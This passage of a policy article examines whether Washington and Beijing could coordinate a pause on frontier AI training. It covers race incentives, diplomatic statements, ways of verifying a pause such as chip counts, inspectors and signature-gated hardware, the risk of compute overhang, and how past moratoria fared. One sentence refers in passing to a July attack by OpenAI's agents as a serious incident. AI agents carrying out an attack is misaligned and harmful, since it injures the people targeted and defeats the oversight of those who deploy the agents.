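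The game may also exaggerate the value of racing alone. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord argued that if the US came close to a technology that could neutralize China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. If the risk were 30% and racing alone also carried a one-in-four chance of a war that left the US with nothing, racing alone would be worth about 0.53, slightly less than keeping the agreement.

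Ord expects the fear to grow. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but later they may only need to look at what existing systems can do. He thinks leaders won't need sophisticated arguments if they believe their own families are in danger. But winning will also look closer by then, and a government that thinks it is about to win has more to give up by slowing down.

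### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By early December 2026, neither government had agreed to slow down, though they had begun to discuss AI's dangers. The leaders of American labs called for a slowdown in September. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

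Less than two weeks later, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had made clear what would count as an incident. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because Trump prefers that term for AI in general. The Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

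A channel for governments to tell each other about AI incidents might spread the fear that makes a slowdown possible, though it can't verify one. If the US government had told the Chinese government directly about something like the July attack by OpenAI's agents, Chinese leaders might have raised their estimate of the risk.

In November Bessent, who had earlier said that the US couldn't pause, said he wanted and expected the two countries to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

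When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said the US opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account describes no specific safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety measures but doesn't say what they are. The most concrete result concerned military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

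The US was meanwhile tightening its limits on AI chip sales to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists this tightening among the threats to better relations. A Chinese official who already suspects that a slowdown is a form of containment would see the new limits as further evidence.

On December 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no, according to a *Global Times* report (2026). She said that countries should improve their safeguards against loss of control in good time, and that China supported talks at the United Nations and practical cooperation toward a global framework.

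Trump rejects global rules, while China wants to negotiate them at the UN. Both governments have agreed to discuss the subject only in their talks with each other. Neither offered in any of these statements to limit training or to let the other inspect a data center.

### How could anyone check?

Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes so many specialized chips. The Sanders-Casar pause would begin at training runs of 10²⁵ operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips run at 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 2,900 of them for 100 days. The newest models probably take far more.

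| Check | What it could reveal | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where the large data centers are | Governments have them, but the images can't show what the chips are computing |
| A count of chips | How much computing power a country has | The US restricts exports, but nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China |
| Chips that report their location | Whether someone has moved them to a secret site | A proposal for future chips |
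| Inspectors in data centers | Whether the machines are idle, or what they are training | Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, but there is no inspection agreement between the US and China |
| Chips that need regular permission to run | Nothing, but they would stop without permission | A proposal |

A complete stop would be easier to check than a speed limit, though many governments reject a stop and might find a limit easier to accept. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors could verify that each country's biggest AI centers were idle, and idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones. To check a speed limit, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, and companies and armies would want to keep that secret.

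Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. He points to the Cold War, when the US and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their numbers of long-range nuclear bombers. Someone eventually thought of sawing the planes in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them, so neither side had to trust a promise or let inspectors into secret buildings. Ord suggests that rival countries could destroy AI chips in the same way, each giving up as much as the other.

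Chips are easier to hide than bombers, which are large and stand in the open. A country could keep thousands of unreported chips in a warehouse, so watching chips being destroyed proves little unless one also knows how many are left. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as an equal cut. Suppose the US has ten million chips and China has two million. If each destroys one million, the American advantage grows from 5:1 to 9:1, but if each destroys half, it stays the same. One advantage of destroying chips over switching them off is that a country that wanted to break the agreement would first have to replace them.

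Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time, according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*. He would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that needed up to three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The hardware would stop if it didn't receive the signatures.

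The signatures would not be tied to particular machines, so authorizing one machine would authorize them all. This addresses the race game, because no government could keep its own chips running while its rival's were off. But safety researchers would lose their computing power too, just when Buterin hopes people will work on the problem as if in wartime. If all three signatures were necessary, any one of the bodies could shut down the world's AI hardware by refusing to sign. And someone would have to install the trusted chips years before the emergency, or most existing hardware would be unaffected.

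Better methods would gradually undo this limit, as they would Aguirre's caps. If methods improved 2.5-fold each year, the rate Aguirre cites, then after two years of Buterin's pause a 90% cut would leave researchers with the equivalent of 62% of the original computing power, and a 99% cut would leave them with 6%. Methods would probably improve more slowly than that, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

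After five years at this rate, matching a training run that once took 2,900 chips for 100 days would take about 30 chips for 100 days, or eight chips for a year. Inspectors could no longer look only for giant data centers. Even the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would let someone own eight chips without monitoring.

### What piles up during a pause

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, refused to sign the 2023 pause letter. He said the whole world, including China, would have to pause, and asked who would monitor it. He also argued that a pause could make things worse, because companies would keep improving chips and building data centers during a ten-year moratorium. When it ended, a programmer in their parents' garage would have a home computer with the power of a data center. The world would then depend on "random actors" instead of today's few leading developers, who all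 know one another.

Hassabis's garage programmer scenario requires both chipmaking and AI research to continue throughout the moratorium. The price of computing has halved about every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, the same money would buy 10 to 30 times as much computing after ten years, but a home computer would still be far weaker than a data center with tens of thousands of chips. If methods also improved 2.5-fold a year, one home computer could do what takes roughly 100,000 to 300,000 today.

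Experience with frontier models doesn't build up during a pause, because developers gain it by training each large model and watching people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of AI's progress comes from more and better chips, a quarter from better methods and a quarter from this experience. During a two-year pause on training, chips could build up a year's worth of progress and methods half a year's worth. When the pause ended, AI would quickly jump ahead by 18 months, and any dangerous level it still hadn't reached would arrive only six months later than without a pause.

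| During a two-year pause on training | Progress that piles up | Real delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as before | 18 months | 6 months |
| Progress from chips slows by half | 12 months | 12 months |
| Progress from chips stops | 6 months | 18 months |
| Progress from chips and methods stops | None | 24 months |

Overhang is a strong argument against pausing training alone, but it also supports slowing chip production at the same time. Ord notes that only a handful of companies make the crucial equipment for producing chips, so governments could restrict that equipment. He adds that a long moratorium might discourage speculative investment. A company has little reason to buy chips for a training run that may never be legal.

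Even with some overhang, a delay followed by a jump may be better than no delay. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of it each year. A real delay of six months would lower the risk to about 47%, so the pause would still be worthwhile for safety if the jump added less than three percentage points. If progress from chips stopped, the delay would be 18 months and the risk would fall to about 43%, so the pause would be worthwhile even if the jump added seven points.

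A sudden jump could well add that much. Researchers would have less time with models just below the dangerous level, and society would not have the small accidents that usually prompt new rules. Ord also worries that many developers would gather just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it was lifted. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps, but they would have to keep the inspectors in place after the pause officially ended.

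### How a pause can go wrong

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most involve one of four problems: the work moves elsewhere, the pause comes too early, it becomes permanent, or enforcing it gives someone too much power. Past moratoria give some idea of how serious each problem is.

**The work moves elsewhere.** Belrose warned that research could move to illegal labs and uncooperative countries. It could also move from companies to the military if the rules exempted national security. The military would have less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Countries could also accuse one another of cheating, rightly or wrongly. If inspectors had a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest country each year, the chance of at least one false accusation within a decade would be about 40%.

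In 2014 the US government paused its funding for gain-of-function research, which could make certain viruses more dangerous, but the pause didn't bind foreign governments or private funders. Tax havens are even less encouraging, because they survive although most governments want them gone. A country that stayed outside an AI agreement could gain far more than a tax haven does.

**The pause comes too early.** If nothing bad happens, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Ignored warnings could have the same effect. The history so far is fairly reassuring. In 1974 leading biologists agreed to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. There had been no disaster, and many of their fears later looked exaggerated, but the moratorium didn't discredit caution in biology. AI companies ignored the 2023 letter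 and no catastrophe followed, yet the calls for a slowdown were much stronger three years later.

**A pause could become permanent.** Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. It could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then others with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but that a single international body might delay indefinitely.

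Some moratoria have ended. The one on recombinant DNA lasted less than a year, until scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The American pause on gain-of-function funding ended in 2017, when the government introduced a new review process. In both cases, researchers wanted to resume their work, and new rules allowed them to.

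The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed and exploded dozens of bombs within a few months, including the most powerful in history, and the US quickly resumed as well. Two years later, the three countries signed a treaty that permanently banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could check compliance. That ban lasted, but testing moved underground, which the treaty allowed because those tests were harder to detect. France and China didn't sign, and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

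Moratoria on cloning humans also became bans in many countries. Ord points out that nobody watches every laboratory to enforce them, and that most researchers don't want to clone people. He thinks AI researchers could likewise come to see some kinds of work as profoundly wrong. That may be possible for a narrow practice, such as training models to reason in a way that people can't read, but it is much less likely for the whole pursuit of more capable AI, which many researchers believe will cure diseases. Because of that belief, an AI pause also seems more likely to end than the bans on cloning, as long as somebody writes the rules for ending it.

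**Enforcement concentrates power.** A strong system of control could push the world toward totalitarianism. We can learn little about this danger from past moratoria, because they required little policing. The biologists of 1974 were a small community who wanted to publish their results, and governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from another continent. Enforcement of an AI pause could also start out light, since inspectors would only have to watch a limited number of data centers. But it would have to become more intrusive the longer the pause lasted. If training a dangerous model eventually took only a few dozen chips, inspectors would have to watch ordinary offices and homes.

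Measures against one problem can also make another worse. Tight worldwide enforcement would stop work from moving elsewhere, but it would also leave no country where work could restart, so the pause would be more likely to become permanent. Bostrom therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead time for safety work. That requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But the leading developers are only a few months apart, so it can't gain much time.

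He also describes a limited agreement in which the US and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centers were idle. If the suspension lasted six months and methods improved 2.5-fold a year, the training run that once took 2,900 chips for 100 days would still take about 1,800 chips. Inspectors could therefore keep looking for large data centers without monitoring everyone else's computers.
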